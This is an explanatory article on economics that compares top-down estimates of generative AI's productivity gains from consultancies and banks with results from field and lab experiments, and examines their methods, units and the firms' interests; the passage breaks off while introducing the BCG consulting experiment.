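# Consultancy estimates of AI's productivity gains compared with field experiments

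## What the two kinds of estimate measure

Generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, produce text, images or code on request. Since 2023, two groups have tried to estimate the effect of these systems on productivity, meaning how much people produce for the work they put in. Consultancies and banks take lists of work tasks, judge how much of that work AI could do or speed up, and estimate what the result is worth in money. Economists give an AI tool to some people in a workplace or set exercise and not (or not yet) to others, then measure how much each group gets done.

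Estimates of AI's economic gains look very different from one another. In June 2023 the consultancy McKinsey put the potential value of generative AI at between $2.6 trillion and $4.4 trillion a year. Gordon and Murray (2023) reported this in *Generative A.I. could add $4.4 trillion to the global economy*, a headline that gives only the upper figure. In the March 2023 research note *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at the investment bank Goldman Sachs put the eventual gain at 7% of world GDP, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) expects a gain of no more than 0.66% over ten years in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to labor and capital together.

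Studies of individual workers give different figures again. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) found that customer support agents became 14% more productive with an AI assistant, and the version published in 2025 put the gain at 15%. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) found a 26% gain among software developers at three companies. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) found a 56% gain on a programming exercise.

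Readers usually see these estimates together. Within a few lines, Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI* cites the International Monetary Fund's estimate that AI will affect almost 40% of jobs, Goldman Sachs' 7%, and a McKinsey range of $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion that covers older kinds of AI as well as generative AI. Readers can't rank these figures as they stand because the figures measure different things.

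| Figure | What it counts | Period | Did anyone observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 to 4.4 trillion dollars a year | Value to businesses worldwide of 63 uses of generative AI | No date | No |
| 7% | Size of world GDP | Ten years, starting once adoption is widespread | No |
| 0.66% | TFP in the United States | Total over ten years | In part: the savings per task come from studies, the share of tasks from judgment |
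| 15% | Customer issues resolved per hour at one firm | 2020 to 2021 | Yes |
| 26% | Pieces of code completed per week by developers who used the tool | 2022 to 2023 | Yes |
| 56% | Minutes saved on one programming exercise | 2022 | Yes |

### Units

GDP measures output, and labor productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) also accounts for capital, meaning the machines, buildings and software that people work with, so it rises only when the same labor and capital produce more. If a company buys its staff better computers and each employee gets more done, labor productivity rises, but TFP excludes the part of the increase that is a return on the computers.

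Acemoglu's estimate depends heavily on whether it measures TFP or GDP. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his GDP estimate as 1.1 to 1.6% over the ten years, about twice his TFP estimate of 0.66%, because GDP also grows when firms invest more. Goldman Sachs' 7% is more than ten times his TFP figure but only four to six times his GDP figure. A good part of the apparent gap therefore comes from comparing GDP with TFP. The remaining disagreement is still serious, although Goldman Sachs' figure is for the world and Acemoglu's is for the United States.

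McKinsey's dollar figures are harder to interpret. *Economic Forecast*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, converts them to roughly 2 to 4% of world GDP. That is a fair way to convey their size, but they are not a forecast of GDP. Some of the value is money that companies would stop spending. Gordon and Murray report that generative AI could replace 20 to 45% of current spending on software engineering. Spending less on programming raises a company's profit, but it raises world output only if the programmers go on to make something else.

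### Levels and yearly rates

An estimate of AI's effect can be a level, which is how much larger the economy ends up, or a rate, which is how much faster it grows each year on the way there. Goldman Sachs published both in the same note. The 7% is a level, equal to a world economy almost 7 trillion dollars larger. Hatzius and colleagues also estimate that generative AI could raise US labor productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, which would double its recent average of 1.5%. Over the decade, that extra growth would leave US productivity about 16% higher than it would have been, a larger gain than the 7% estimated for world output.

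The two figures don't fit together neatly. The note estimates a global boost of 1.4 percentage points a year over ten years, which compounds to about 15%, roughly double the 7% in its next paragraph. Hatzius and colleagues do not explain how they get from one figure to the other.

A rate also depends on how long the change takes. In the Goldman Sachs scenarios, the yearly boost halves if the gains arrive over twenty years instead of ten and falls to a third if they take thirty, though the economy ends up about the same size. The ten-year period starts only when about half of businesses have adopted the technology. The bank notes that the productivity booms from the electric motor and the personal computer began about twenty years after each was invented. It gives a range of 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points for the yearly boost, and it considered the effects too uncertain to include in its baseline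 forecasts. The bank gave no date for the 7% gain, so it is inaccurate to quote it as a prediction for the next decade.

Goldman Sachs' later *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* does give a date, estimating that AI will add 0.4 percentage points to US growth by 2034. Converted to yearly figures for comparison, Acemoglu's ten-year totals are about 0.11 to 0.16 points a year for GDP (1.1 to 1.6% in total) and less than 0.07 points a year for TFP (0.66% in total). The MIT article gives about 0.05% a year for productivity, while US productivity growth has averaged about 2% a year since 1947.

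### One call center agent

A task is one piece of work within a job. For a call center agent, the tasks listed in VAView's *Customer Service Representatives* include keeping records of each customer's inquiry, working out charges, filling in contract forms, and passing unresolved complaints to the right department.

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI is judged able to do or speed up. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) popularized the idea in *GPTs are GPTs*, for which they had people and GPT-4 rate occupations. They concluded that about 80% of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% at least half. Hatzius and colleagues use their own measure and get 46% for office and administrative support, the official category that includes call center agents. That 46% is a judgment about what the technology could do, so it would be the same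 if no company ever bought it.

Potential value is exposure expressed in money: what AI would be worth if everyone who could use it did, usually with no date given. For example, Gordon and Murray summarize McKinsey's estimate that generative AI could cut by up to 50% the customer service contacts that human staff handle.

A realized gain is a change in output, cost or revenue measured after AI came into use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 call center agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. Agents who later received an AI assistant had resolved an average of 1.97 issues an hour before it was introduced. The assistant, which suggests replies that the agent can use, edit or ignore, raised that rate by 0.30, or 15.2%. This is much less than the 50% in McKinsey's hypothetical case, but the two figures measure different things, because McKinsey's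 case has a machine handle the contact instead of the agent, while agents in the study still ran every conversation.

### From a speed-up to a cost saving

When call-center agents resolve 15% more issues per hour, the labor time per issue falls by 13%, not 15%. An agent who resolves 1.97 issues an hour spends about 30.5 minutes on each, and one who resolves 2.27 spends about 26.4 minutes. In general, if output per hour grows by a fraction g, labor time per unit falls by 1 − 1/(1 + g), which is 0.13 when g is 0.15.

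The difference between time saved and extra output per hour is negligible for small gains but substantial for large ones, such as the 56%. Peng and colleagues asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server. Those who finished with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, took 71 minutes on average, and those who finished without it took 161. That is 55.8% less time, or about 126% more output per hour. Peng and colleagues call the result "55.8% faster" and also, incorrectly, a 55.8% increase in productivity. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the same result as "twice as quickly", which is closer. The gains in the three worker studies are equivalent to 15, 26 and 126% more output, or 13, 21 and 56% less time for the same work. Converting the 26% to a time saving assumes that developers' weekly hours stayed the same.

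People have applied the 56% figure more broadly than the experiment behind it supports. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, finds that it is the most repeated productivity figure in the literature covered, and that every later extension of the experiment to a broader group of developers produced a lower figure.

Even for the call center, there are two possible figures for time saved, 8.5% and 13%. The average chat got 8.5% shorter, by 3.7 minutes out of 43. But agents handle several chats at once, and with the assistant they handled more at a time. The 13% figure takes this into account, and it is the relevant one for cost because employers pay for agents' hours, not the length of each chat.

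If pay per hour stays the same, labor cost per issue falls by 13%. It probably falls by less at this company, because bonuses make up an estimated 20 to 40% of agents' pay and depend mostly on chats per hour and the share of chats resolved. Total cost falls by a smaller percentage still, because a call center also pays for offices and software. If labor were 70% of total cost, a 13% saving on labor would reduce total cost by 9%, before counting the price of the AI tool.

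The effect on output also depends on how the saved time is used. Suppose an agent used to resolve about 16 issues in an eight-hour shift. With the assistant, the same 16 take just under seven hours, leaving an hour spare. If customers are waiting, the agent helps two more of them and the company's output rises. If no one is waiting, the company can employ fewer agents and its costs fall. In that case, the country produces more only if the people the company did not hire are productive elsewhere. If the agent spends the spare hour idle, neither the company's accounts nor GDP will change.

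The two kinds of estimate differ in how they treat redeployment, economists' term for saved time going to other productive work. Hatzius and colleagues assume that workers whose jobs AI partly covers put "at least some of their freed-up capacity" to productive use, and that most of the 7% of workers whom AI displaces entirely find new jobs that are only slightly less productive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could see agents fill their hours with more chats, but they had no data on wages or on how many agents the company went on to hire.

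### What a comparison group can establish

In a randomized experiment at Microsoft, one of the three companies in the study by Cui and colleagues, about half of 1,746 developers were chosen at random and offered Copilot. Beforehand, the two groups completed nearly the same number of pull requests (packages of code submitted for review), 0.87 and 0.86 per developer each week. Any later gap is therefore due to the tool or to luck. Luck is a real possibility because developers' output varies so much from week to week. The standard error on the study's 26% estimate is 10.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

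The random draw determined only who was offered Copilot. Only 8.5% of the developers offered it signed up in the first two weeks. The 26% estimate is the effect on developers who used Copilot because of the offer, and it may be a poor guide to what colleagues who ignored the email would have gained.

Companies rarely assign software to workers at random, so researchers often rely on staggered rollouts. The Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* describes how they compare workers who get a tool early with similar workers who don't have it yet. In the call center, a limited budget and a shortage of trainers determined the order of the rollout. A simple comparison would have greatly overstated the assistant's effect. Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 issues an hour, nearly 50% more than the 1.7 resolved by agents who never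 got it, but the first group was already resolving 2.0 before the assistant arrived. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate an effect of 24% after adjusting for the month and location, and 15% when they compare each agent with that agent's own earlier record and adjust for growing experience.

That last figure depends on the assumption that the early and late groups would have moved in parallel if nobody had received the tool. Researchers can check whether the groups did so beforehand, but they cannot observe what would have happened afterward. Assigning the tool by lottery would have made this assumption unnecessary.

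Both designs compare colleagues inside the same few companies, so they miss any change that affects both groups equally, such as the company hiring fewer agents or cutting its prices. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their study cannot settle the effect on employment or wages in the wider economy. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review updated in March 2026, the economist Alex Imas adds that even a correctly measured gain may be smaller at larger scales, because a developer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for reviews and attend meetings. The studies also measured tools far weaker than the ones companies were buying in 2026, since the call center's assistant dates from 2020 and the Copilot experiments from 2022 and 2023.

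For comparison with field experiments, a "top-down" estimate is one made from task lists, spending data and expert judgment, without observing any outcome where AI is in use. By that definition, McKinsey's and Goldman Sachs' headline figures are top-down. Acemoglu's is a mixture, because he takes the share of exposed tasks from ratings like Eloundou's and the saving on each task from experiments. People often call the consultancies' and banks' figures "top-down" in a looser sense, although some are sums of many smaller parts. McKinsey reaches its trillions by adding up 63 separate uses of AI, which is why AI Academy's *Unlocking the Value of Generative AI* (2023), an anonymous online digest, describes the method as "bottom-up". Goldman Sachs also builds upward, from the tasks of more than 900 occupations.

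## How consultancies and banks arrive at trillions

McKinsey published its estimate of $2.6 to $4.4 trillion a year in *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023), three months after Goldman Sachs published its 7% estimate. Few of the inputs to either estimate came from observing people use generative AI, and modest changes to some of them change the result by trillions of dollars.

### McKinsey's 63 uses

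McKinsey estimated the value of generative AI in two ways. The well-known range came from a calculation that started from company budgets, and a larger range came from one that started from hours of work.

For the budget calculation, McKinsey listed 63 potential uses of generative AI in 16 business functions, such as marketing, legal work and software engineering. It estimated the benefit as a share of what companies already spend on each function, then applied that share to spending across the world economy. McKinsey puts the benefit in customer care at 30 to 45% of costs, so for a company that spends $10 million a year on it, the estimated benefit is $3 million to $4.5 million. Since this is potential value, the calculation assumes gains of that size throughout the economy.

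About three-quarters of the total comes from four areas: customer operations, marketing and sales, software engineering, and research and development. As a share of spending, the assumed gains are 3 to 5% in sales, 5 to 15% in marketing, 10 to 15% in research and development, 20 to 45% in software and 30 to 45% in customer care. For both customer care and software, McKinsey cites a study of real workers alongside its own range.

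### Customer care and software beside the cited studies

The customer care study is by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who at that time reported a 14% rise in issues resolved per hour. That result can't produce a 30% saving, because it cuts labor time per issue by 12%, which lowers total cost by about 9% if labor is 70% of it.

The rest of McKinsey's figure depends mostly on chatbots handling conversations without a human agent. Its customer care estimate combines faster work by agents with self-service, in which a chatbot settles the customer's question alone, and with more problems solved at first contact. If a chatbot took half of all contacts, the most McKinsey thought possible, at negligible cost, and agents dealt with the other half in 12% less time, labor would fall by 56% and total cost by 39%, which is inside McKinsey's range. In this example, which uses illustrative inputs rather than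 McKinsey's own, the chatbot alone accounts for 35 of the 39 points. The call center study tested only the agents' faster work, which accounts for the other four. The true saving would probably be smaller, because chatbots take the easy questions and leave agents with the slow ones.

McKinsey later published better evidence on self-service. Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025), in *Agents, robots, and us*, describe a utility that takes more than seven million support calls a year. Its old automated phone system resolved about 10% of inquiries. AI agents now handle roughly 40% of calls and resolve more than 80% of those without a person, and the average cost per call has fallen by about half. That exceeds the 2023 range, but it comes from one unnamed company that McKinsey chose, with no comparison group. Resolving about a third of all calls without a person would not by itself halve the average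 cost, so some of the saving must come from elsewhere.

McKinsey estimates that AI could save 20 to 45% of spending on software. It cites a Copilot experiment by Peng and colleagues in which programmers finished a task in 56% less time. It makes sense that the estimate is lower than the experimental result, because software departments also pay for meetings, planning and maintenance. To save 20% of spending, about 36% of it would have to go on work that AI shortens as much as it shortened that task. Saving 45% would require a share of 80%, which is hard to believe because the experiment tested only one small, self-contained programming task.

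McKinsey's estimate covers writing new code, correcting and restructuring old code, finding the causes of faults and drafting system designs. Even so, the 21% reduction in time per piece of code that Cui and colleagues later found would only just reach the bottom of McKinsey's range if it applied to all of a software department's spending. Those experiments used early tools, and current ones may produce gains within or above that range, but the evidence McKinsey had in 2023 did not establish it.

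### McKinsey's count of working hours

The other calculation covers all work, including work outside the 63 uses. The team broke about 850 occupations into about 2,100 activities and identified which of 18 human capabilities each activity requires, and at what level. The capabilities include understanding language, logical reasoning, sensing emotion and fine motor control. The team then surveyed experts on when technology would reach each level. In this method, a machine can do an activity only once it has every capability the activity requires, so an activity that involves reading a customer's mood stays with people until machines can do that.

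By this method, generative AI is worth $6.1 trillion to $7.9 trillion a year. This range already includes productivity gains from the 63 uses, so adding the two ranges together would count those gains twice. McKinsey attributes another $11.0 trillion to $17.7 trillion to older kinds of AI, which brings the total to the $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion that Walsh quotes.

To convert work hours into annual growth, McKinsey had to estimate when activities would be automated. In its model, employers begin to automate an activity when doing so costs no more than the wages of the people who do it, so rich countries start sooner. Adoption then takes 8 to 27 years, a range McKinsey based on earlier technologies. McKinsey's earlier totals, in the trillions, did not include this timing. Yee and colleagues later confirmed that those totals were based on technical feasibility alone, with no time frame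 for adoption.

McKinsey's estimate is much more modest once it accounts for the timing of adoption. It projects that generative AI will add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth through 2040, which compounds over 17 years to about 2 to 11% more output per hour. Goldman Sachs estimates 1.5 points a year for the United States, more than double the top of McKinsey's range, although McKinsey is known for the bigger numbers.

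Even the modest figure depends on redeployment: McKinsey assumes that workers put the hours AI saves into other work at today's productivity.

McKinsey also gives a range of 0.5 to 3.4 points a year, which covers all automation technologies together, including robots and conventional software. Anyone who quotes that range as the effect of generative AI alone overstates McKinsey's estimate for generative AI about fivefold.

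### How Goldman Sachs gets to a quarter of all work

Hatzius and colleagues built their estimate on O*NET, a US government database that describes the content of jobs. It sorts work into 39 general activities and rates how hard each one is in a given job, from 1 to 7. Based on earlier studies of likely AI uses, they marked 13 of the 39 as exposed to AI, including getting information, documenting it and performing administrative tasks.

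They then assumed that AI could manage these activities up to difficulty 4. Under this assumption, AI can complete tax forms for a small business, which is rated 4, but can't study international tax law, which is rated 6. It can evaluate a complicated insurance claim but can't rule on a complicated motion in court. To calculate each occupation's exposure, they averaged over its essential tasks, giving more weight to important and complex ones. They set exposure to zero for occupations where people spend much of their time outdoors or doing physical labor.

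The average for all American workers is 25% of current work. The share is 46% for office support, 44% for legal work, 33% for community and social services, 29% for computing and mathematical jobs, and 6% for construction. Computing ranks below community and social services because the method scores generic activities like "processing information" and has no separate entry for writing code. That ranking looks odd now that so much of the experimental evidence for gains comes from programmers.

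Hatzius and colleagues describe their 25% as conservative because five earlier studies, some of which included robots, ranged from 23 to 47%. When they extend the estimate to the rest of the world, leaving out farm work in poorer countries, the exposed share is 18%, the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs. This total adds up parts of jobs, so four people who each have a quarter of their work exposed count as one full-time job, though all four may keep their jobs.

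Hatzius and colleagues then divide workers into three groups by the share of their job's weighted tasks that AI can do. They treat workers as replaced if the share is at least 50%, helped if it is 10 to 49%, and unaffected if it is below 10%. By these cutoffs, 7% of US workers count as replaced, 63% as helped and 30% as unaffected. They say they chose the cutoffs for illustration.

### Where the gain for helped workers comes from

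Exposure determines how many workers gain, but not how much each one gains. To estimate the gain per worker, Hatzius and colleagues used five academic studies of companies that had adopted AI. Adoption raised the yearly growth of output per worker by between 1.7 and 6.8 percentage points, with a median of 2.6. Four of the five results lie between 1.7 and 2.7, and the outlier raises the average to 3.1. They summarize these results as a boost of 2 to 3 points a year.

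All five studies date from 2019 to 2022, so they describe companies using earlier AI, which classifies text, recognizes images and makes statistical predictions. None of them measures the effect of giving office workers a chatbot. Hatzius and colleagues acknowledge that differences in capability make it hard to apply the results to newer AI, and in March 2023 they had few experiments with language models to use instead.

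Still, most of the forecast rests on these studies. If 63% of workers gain 2 percentage points a year, the whole workforce gains about 1.3, which is most of the 1.5 that Goldman Sachs published. The bank's scenario with no displaced workers gives 1.2.

The assumption is also generous, though the yearly rate makes this hard to see. Two to three percentage points a year for ten years makes a worker 22 to 34% more productive. The call center agents gained 15% on the tasks the tool was built for, while Goldman Sachs applies its gain to all the work of anyone AI helps, including the tasks AI cannot do. Goldman's figure could still turn out right if tools keep improving and workers gain again with each generation, but in 2023 that was a guess about future technology.

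The other source of growth is the 7% of workers whom AI replaces. Hatzius and colleagues assume that most of them find new jobs, citing research showing that 60% of today's workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But they also show that since the 1980s technology has displaced workers faster than it has created new roles, and they conclude that AI could reduce the demand for labor in the near term.

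Their estimated productivity boost rises from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points in the scenario where AI displaces many more workers, because fewer people produce the same output and anyone who finds no new job drops out of the calculation.

Hatzius and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the tasks AI can do:

| How capable AI becomes | Share of US work exposed | Added productivity growth, points a year |
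|---|---|---|
| Much weaker (difficulty 2) | 14% | 0.3 |
| Slightly weaker | 20% | 0.8 |
| Baseline (difficulty 4) | 25% | 1.5 |
| Slightly stronger | 26% | 2.4 |
| Much stronger (difficulty 6) | 27% | 2.9 |

Between the baseline and the strongest AI, the exposed share of work rises by only two points, yet the growth boost almost doubles. The most likely reason is the 50% cutoff. As AI handles harder tasks, more jobs pass the cutoff and count as replaced rather than helped, and the calculation assigns a much bigger saving to a replaced job. So a cutoff chosen for illustration has a large influence on the upper end of the range. Hatzius and colleagues also chose difficulty 4 with the AI models of early 2023 in mind. Anyone repeating the estimate with today's models would set the difficulty level higher and get an answer closer to 2.9.

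### From 1.5 points to 0.4

Seven months later, Goldman Sachs included AI in its official forecasts for the first time, but with a much smaller effect. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023), the bank expected AI to add 0.1 percentage points to US growth in 2027 and 0.4 in 2034. If the boost rises in a straight line between those years, it makes the economy about 2% larger by the end of 2034. That is close to the 1.1 to 1.6% that Acemoglu expects over ten years, and far below the 16% that an extra 1.5 points a year would add over a decade.

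Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, who wrote the March note's analysis for Goldman Sachs, kept their estimate of a 1.5-point yearly boost from widespread adoption over ten years. Goldman Sachs reports that they now put the long-run gain in world GDP, taken at face value, at as much as 15%, which matches ten years of that boost rather than the March note's 7%. They then gave two reasons to expect less.

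Briggs and Kodnani mainly correct for double counting. Goldman Sachs' ordinary forecasts already assume that new technology keeps raising productivity, and in recent decades most of that technology has been computers and software. If AI continues that trend, adding its full effect to the forecasts counts some of the gain twice. They also note that productivity growth tends to slow as countries develop, so some of AI's contribution will offset that slowdown.

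The 0.4 therefore measures how much AI raises the forecast. AI's total contribution could be larger, because some of it is already in the trend. Timing also lowers the number, because the boom in the March note requires widespread adoption. In 2024, Briggs said in Goldman Sachs' *AI is showing very positive signs of boosting GDP* that he did not expect a big effect on productivity until more companies used AI in regular work.

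Goldman Sachs' forecast has barely changed since. The bank's *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) projects US productivity growth of 1.7% a year through 2029 and 1.9% in the early 2030s. With slow workforce growth, that gives potential GDP growth (the rate the economy can sustain) of 2.3% in the early 2030s, the same rate the bank forecast in 2023 for actual growth in 2034. The economist Manuel Abecasis, who led the work, says growth could be lower if AI spending underperforms, or much faster if progress leads to artificial general intelligence, which could make human input redundant in knowledge work. The 2.3% forecast does not include the effects of artificial general intelligence.

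### McKinsey's later totals

McKinsey has published new totals since 2023, each with a different definition:

| Published | Dollars a year | What it covers | Date attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 2.6 to 4.4 trillion | World, 63 uses of generative AI | None |
| June 2023 | 6.1 to 7.9 trillion | World, all work that generative AI can help with | None |
| November 2025 | 6.4 trillion | US, all automation that is technically possible | None |
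| November 2025 | 2.9 trillion | US, automation that employers adopt | 2030 |
| October 2026 | 2.5 trillion | World, selected tasks where AI is worth its cost | None |

The November 2025 estimate is the simplest to reproduce. Yee and colleagues took the hours that Americans work in each occupation, multiplied them by 2024 wages, and counted only the share they expect employers to automate by 2030. Across the economy that share is 27%, halfway between a fast and a slow scenario. They judge that existing technology, some of it shown only in laboratories, could automate 57% of US work hours. Limiting the estimate to automation expected by 2030 cut the total from $6.4 trillion to $2.9 trillion.

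The date is the big improvement on the 2023 method, because readers in 2030 will be able to check the claim. But reaching 27% of all working hours in about five years would be fast. Yee and colleagues note that electricity took more than 30 years to spread. Generative AI accounts for only $1.4 trillion of the total, and the other $1.5 trillion comes from older capabilities such as traditional machine learning.

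The $2.9 trillion is the wage bill for hours that machines could take over. Yee and colleagues left out the cost of buying and running the machines, which overstates the gain, and what people would produce in the time they get back, which understates it. In a note at the end of the report, they write that the effect on GDP depends on how people use that time, which they did not analyze. The figure is therefore compatible with a large rise in GDP, or with a small rise and high unemployment.

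EconoTimes' *McKinsey Models $850 Billion Cut to AI Work Value Under Higher Costs* (2026) reports that an October 2026 McKinsey analysis valued selected workplace tasks where using AI is cost-effective at $2.52 trillion a year worldwide. When McKinsey raised the assumed cost of AI by 30%, the total fell by 34%, to $1.67 trillion. A drop that steep implies that AI is only moderately cheaper than the alternative for much of this work, so the estimate depends on prices that can change within months.

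*AI could create $2.5 trillion in annual value globally* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, gives the corresponding US figures, $960 billion falling to $640 billion. The $960 billion is not directly comparable with the $2.9 trillion of a year earlier, because it covers a narrower set of work and excludes tasks where AI does not pay. The same analysis estimates that the world could spend about $7 trillion on AI infrastructure by 2030, and that investors would need about $760 billion in annual profit to justify it, or 30% of the estimated $2.5 trillion in annual value. If AI suppliers raise prices to earn that profit, users will move closer to the higher-cost case.

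### PwC's model of the whole economy

The accounting and consulting firm PwC used a different method in *Sizing the prize* (2017), published five years before ChatGPT. It fed its assumptions about AI into a model that simulates how prices, wages and trade adjust across economies. Unlike McKinsey's sums of costs and wages, this model produces a GDP figure directly. PwC estimated that AI could make world GDP up to 14% larger in 2030, a gain of $15.7 trillion. Only $6.6 trillion of that would come from productivity. The other $9.1 trillion would come from consumers buying more because AI makes products better and more varied, an effect that no workplace experiment measures.

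In its 2025 research program *Value in Motion*, PwC replaced the single figure with scenarios for 2035. AI adds about 15 percentage points to world GDP if people trust it and companies deploy it responsibly, about 8 in a middle case, and about 1 in the worst. PwC mainly varies how societies handle AI, while Goldman Sachs varies how capable AI becomes. The range from 1 to 15 points covers nearly every forecast, including those of skeptics, so actual results are unlikely to contradict it.

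### What the firms sell and what they disclose

McKinsey earns fees by advising companies on adopting AI, and a large estimate of AI's potential value gives companies a reason to hire an adviser. The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm that published the 2025 report, states that McKinsey's partners fund its work and that no business, government or other institution commissions or funds it. The report therefore had no outside sponsor, but the firm still has an interest in its findings. This interest is easiest to see in how McKinsey explains disappointing results. Yee and colleagues report that nearly 90% of companies have invested in AI and fewer than 40% see measurable gains, and suggest that this may be because companies apply AI to single tasks instead of redesigning whole workflows. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey of companies, makes the same case. The explanation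 may well be true, since the gains from earlier technologies also came late. But McKinsey sells workflow redesign, and because its estimate of potential value has no date attached, any shortfall can be blamed on the customer.

McKinsey does qualify its figures clearly. Yee and colleagues state that the 57% is not a forecast of job losses. IANS reports that McKinsey called the October 2026 figures a modeled scenario, not a prediction. The October analysis also warns that many companies adopt AI without checking whether it pays.

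Goldman Sachs trades securities, advises companies and manages money for clients, many of whom invest in AI. According to the disclosures in its March 2023 note, the bank pays its analysts partly according to its overall profits, including investment banking revenue, but generally bars them from owning securities in the area they cover. The four authors certify in the note that the bank's business interests did not influence their views. In 2026 Goldman Sachs presented its chief economist Jan Hatzius's views on AI and jobs to wealth management clients, beside an invitation to speak with an adviser about AI investment strategy.

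The bank's published research has not always been optimistic, though. The bank left AI out of its forecasts at first, and later added only a fraction of the boost it had estimated for full adoption. Three years later, a Goldman Sachs economist found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy, but gains of about 30% in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*).

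PwC also sells AI consulting, and some of its published results fit poorly with its 15-point estimate. In PwC's 2026 survey of 4,454 chief executives, cited in The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional*, 56% said they had got nothing out of their AI investments and 12% said they had seen both higher revenue and lower costs.

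## Controlled experiments on writing, coding and consulting tasks

McKinsey and Goldman Sachs both needed a figure for how much AI speeds up a worker. The simplest way to get one is to recruit people, give them all the same task, and randomly choose who may use the AI tool. Researchers can then time the work to the minute and grade the results. The Copilot experiment that McKinsey cited used this design, as did two other well-known early experiments, on professional writing and management consulting. All three took place in 2022 and 2023 with models that OpenAI replaced long ago. The percentages from these experiments are out of date, though people still quote them, and researchers have since run similar experiments with newer models.

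### Minutes saved

Peng and colleagues ran the Copilot experiment in May and June 2022, when the tool used a model called Codex. Their programmers wrote a toy web server that had to read a text request and return the correct reply, with no real network traffic. Participants could see the twelve automatic tests their code had to pass, and timing ended when the code passed them all. Pay depended on speed, from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

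The 56% time saving has a wide margin of error, from 21 to 89%. It also covers only the people who finished, 35 of the 45 with Copilot and 35 of the 50 without. Random assignment made the two groups similar at the start, but the finishers may have differed. If Copilot helped some weaker programmers finish who would otherwise have given up, their slow times would make the measured saving smaller than the true one. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

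In another early experiment, described in *Vibe Coding*, more than forty McKinsey developers worked both with and without AI, and the time savings were of the same order as Copilot's. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reports a randomized trial at Google in which developers with AI were about 21% faster.

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tested office writing in early 2023. They gave 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, two assignments of 20 to 30 minutes each, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Everyone wrote the first without AI. Before the second, half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and the other half signed up for an unrelated document editor so that both groups had the same inconvenience. On the second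 assignment, people without ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average, and people with it took 11 minutes (40%) less.

Noy and Zhang also saved a copy of each text every minute to see how participants spent their time. A third of the ChatGPT group reported submitting ChatGPT's draft unedited. Another 53% said they had edited it, but on average they worked for only 3.3 minutes after pasting it in, and those who spent longer did not get higher grades. Most of the 40% time saving therefore came from participants submitting GPT-3.5's text with little or no editing.

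Two later experiments with newer AI found smaller time savings, on different tasks. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues gave 1,174 Argentine adults a business problem in late 2025. Each participant had to reply to an email from a fictional boss, which had a report attached, with a diagnosis and a solution. About half could use an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. People without it needed only about 10.5 minutes, which left little time to save. The assistant saved 1.0 minute (9%) for people with less education and 1.5 minutes (15%) for people with more.

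Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, timed 50 product designers and 50 product managers as they made three changes to a social media app: a dark color scheme, a new menu entry and a pop-out comment panel. Half used Figma Make, which turns written instructions into working designs, and half edited by hand. A moderator stopped the clock only when the design matched a target picture, which kept quality roughly equal. Among people who completed the tasks, those with AI took about 20% less time. Most of that saving came from the product managers, and the designers' overall saving was small enough to be due to chance. All four authors work at Figma, which sells the tool, but an outside firm recruited the participants and moderated the sessions.

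### Better answers and persuasive mistakes

Many people worked both better and faster with AI. Noy and Zhang had three experienced professionals grade each text from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT. Using ChatGPT raised the average grade by 18%. Graders often disagreed about the same text, but they could not deliberately favor either group, and their disagreements largely cancel out over hundreds of texts. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), an experiment with thirteen AI models, also found an 18% rise in quality.

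In Argentina, the quality gain was much larger than the time gain. Cruces and colleagues scored each reply from 0 to 10 for content and writing, and reported the gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. AI raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among less-educated participants and by 0.83 among the others. Less-educated people with AI outscored better-educated people without it. A language model graded the replies, and two students who didn't know who had used AI graded a tenth of them and largely agreed with the model. Measuring only the time saved would miss most of this gain, but the monetary value of a better email is hard to estimate.

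The consulting experiment found both a large gain and a large loss in quality. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute (D3), describes how Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and coauthors tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in 2023. Some consultants got GPT-4, some got GPT-4 and brief training in writing prompts, and the rest worked without AI.

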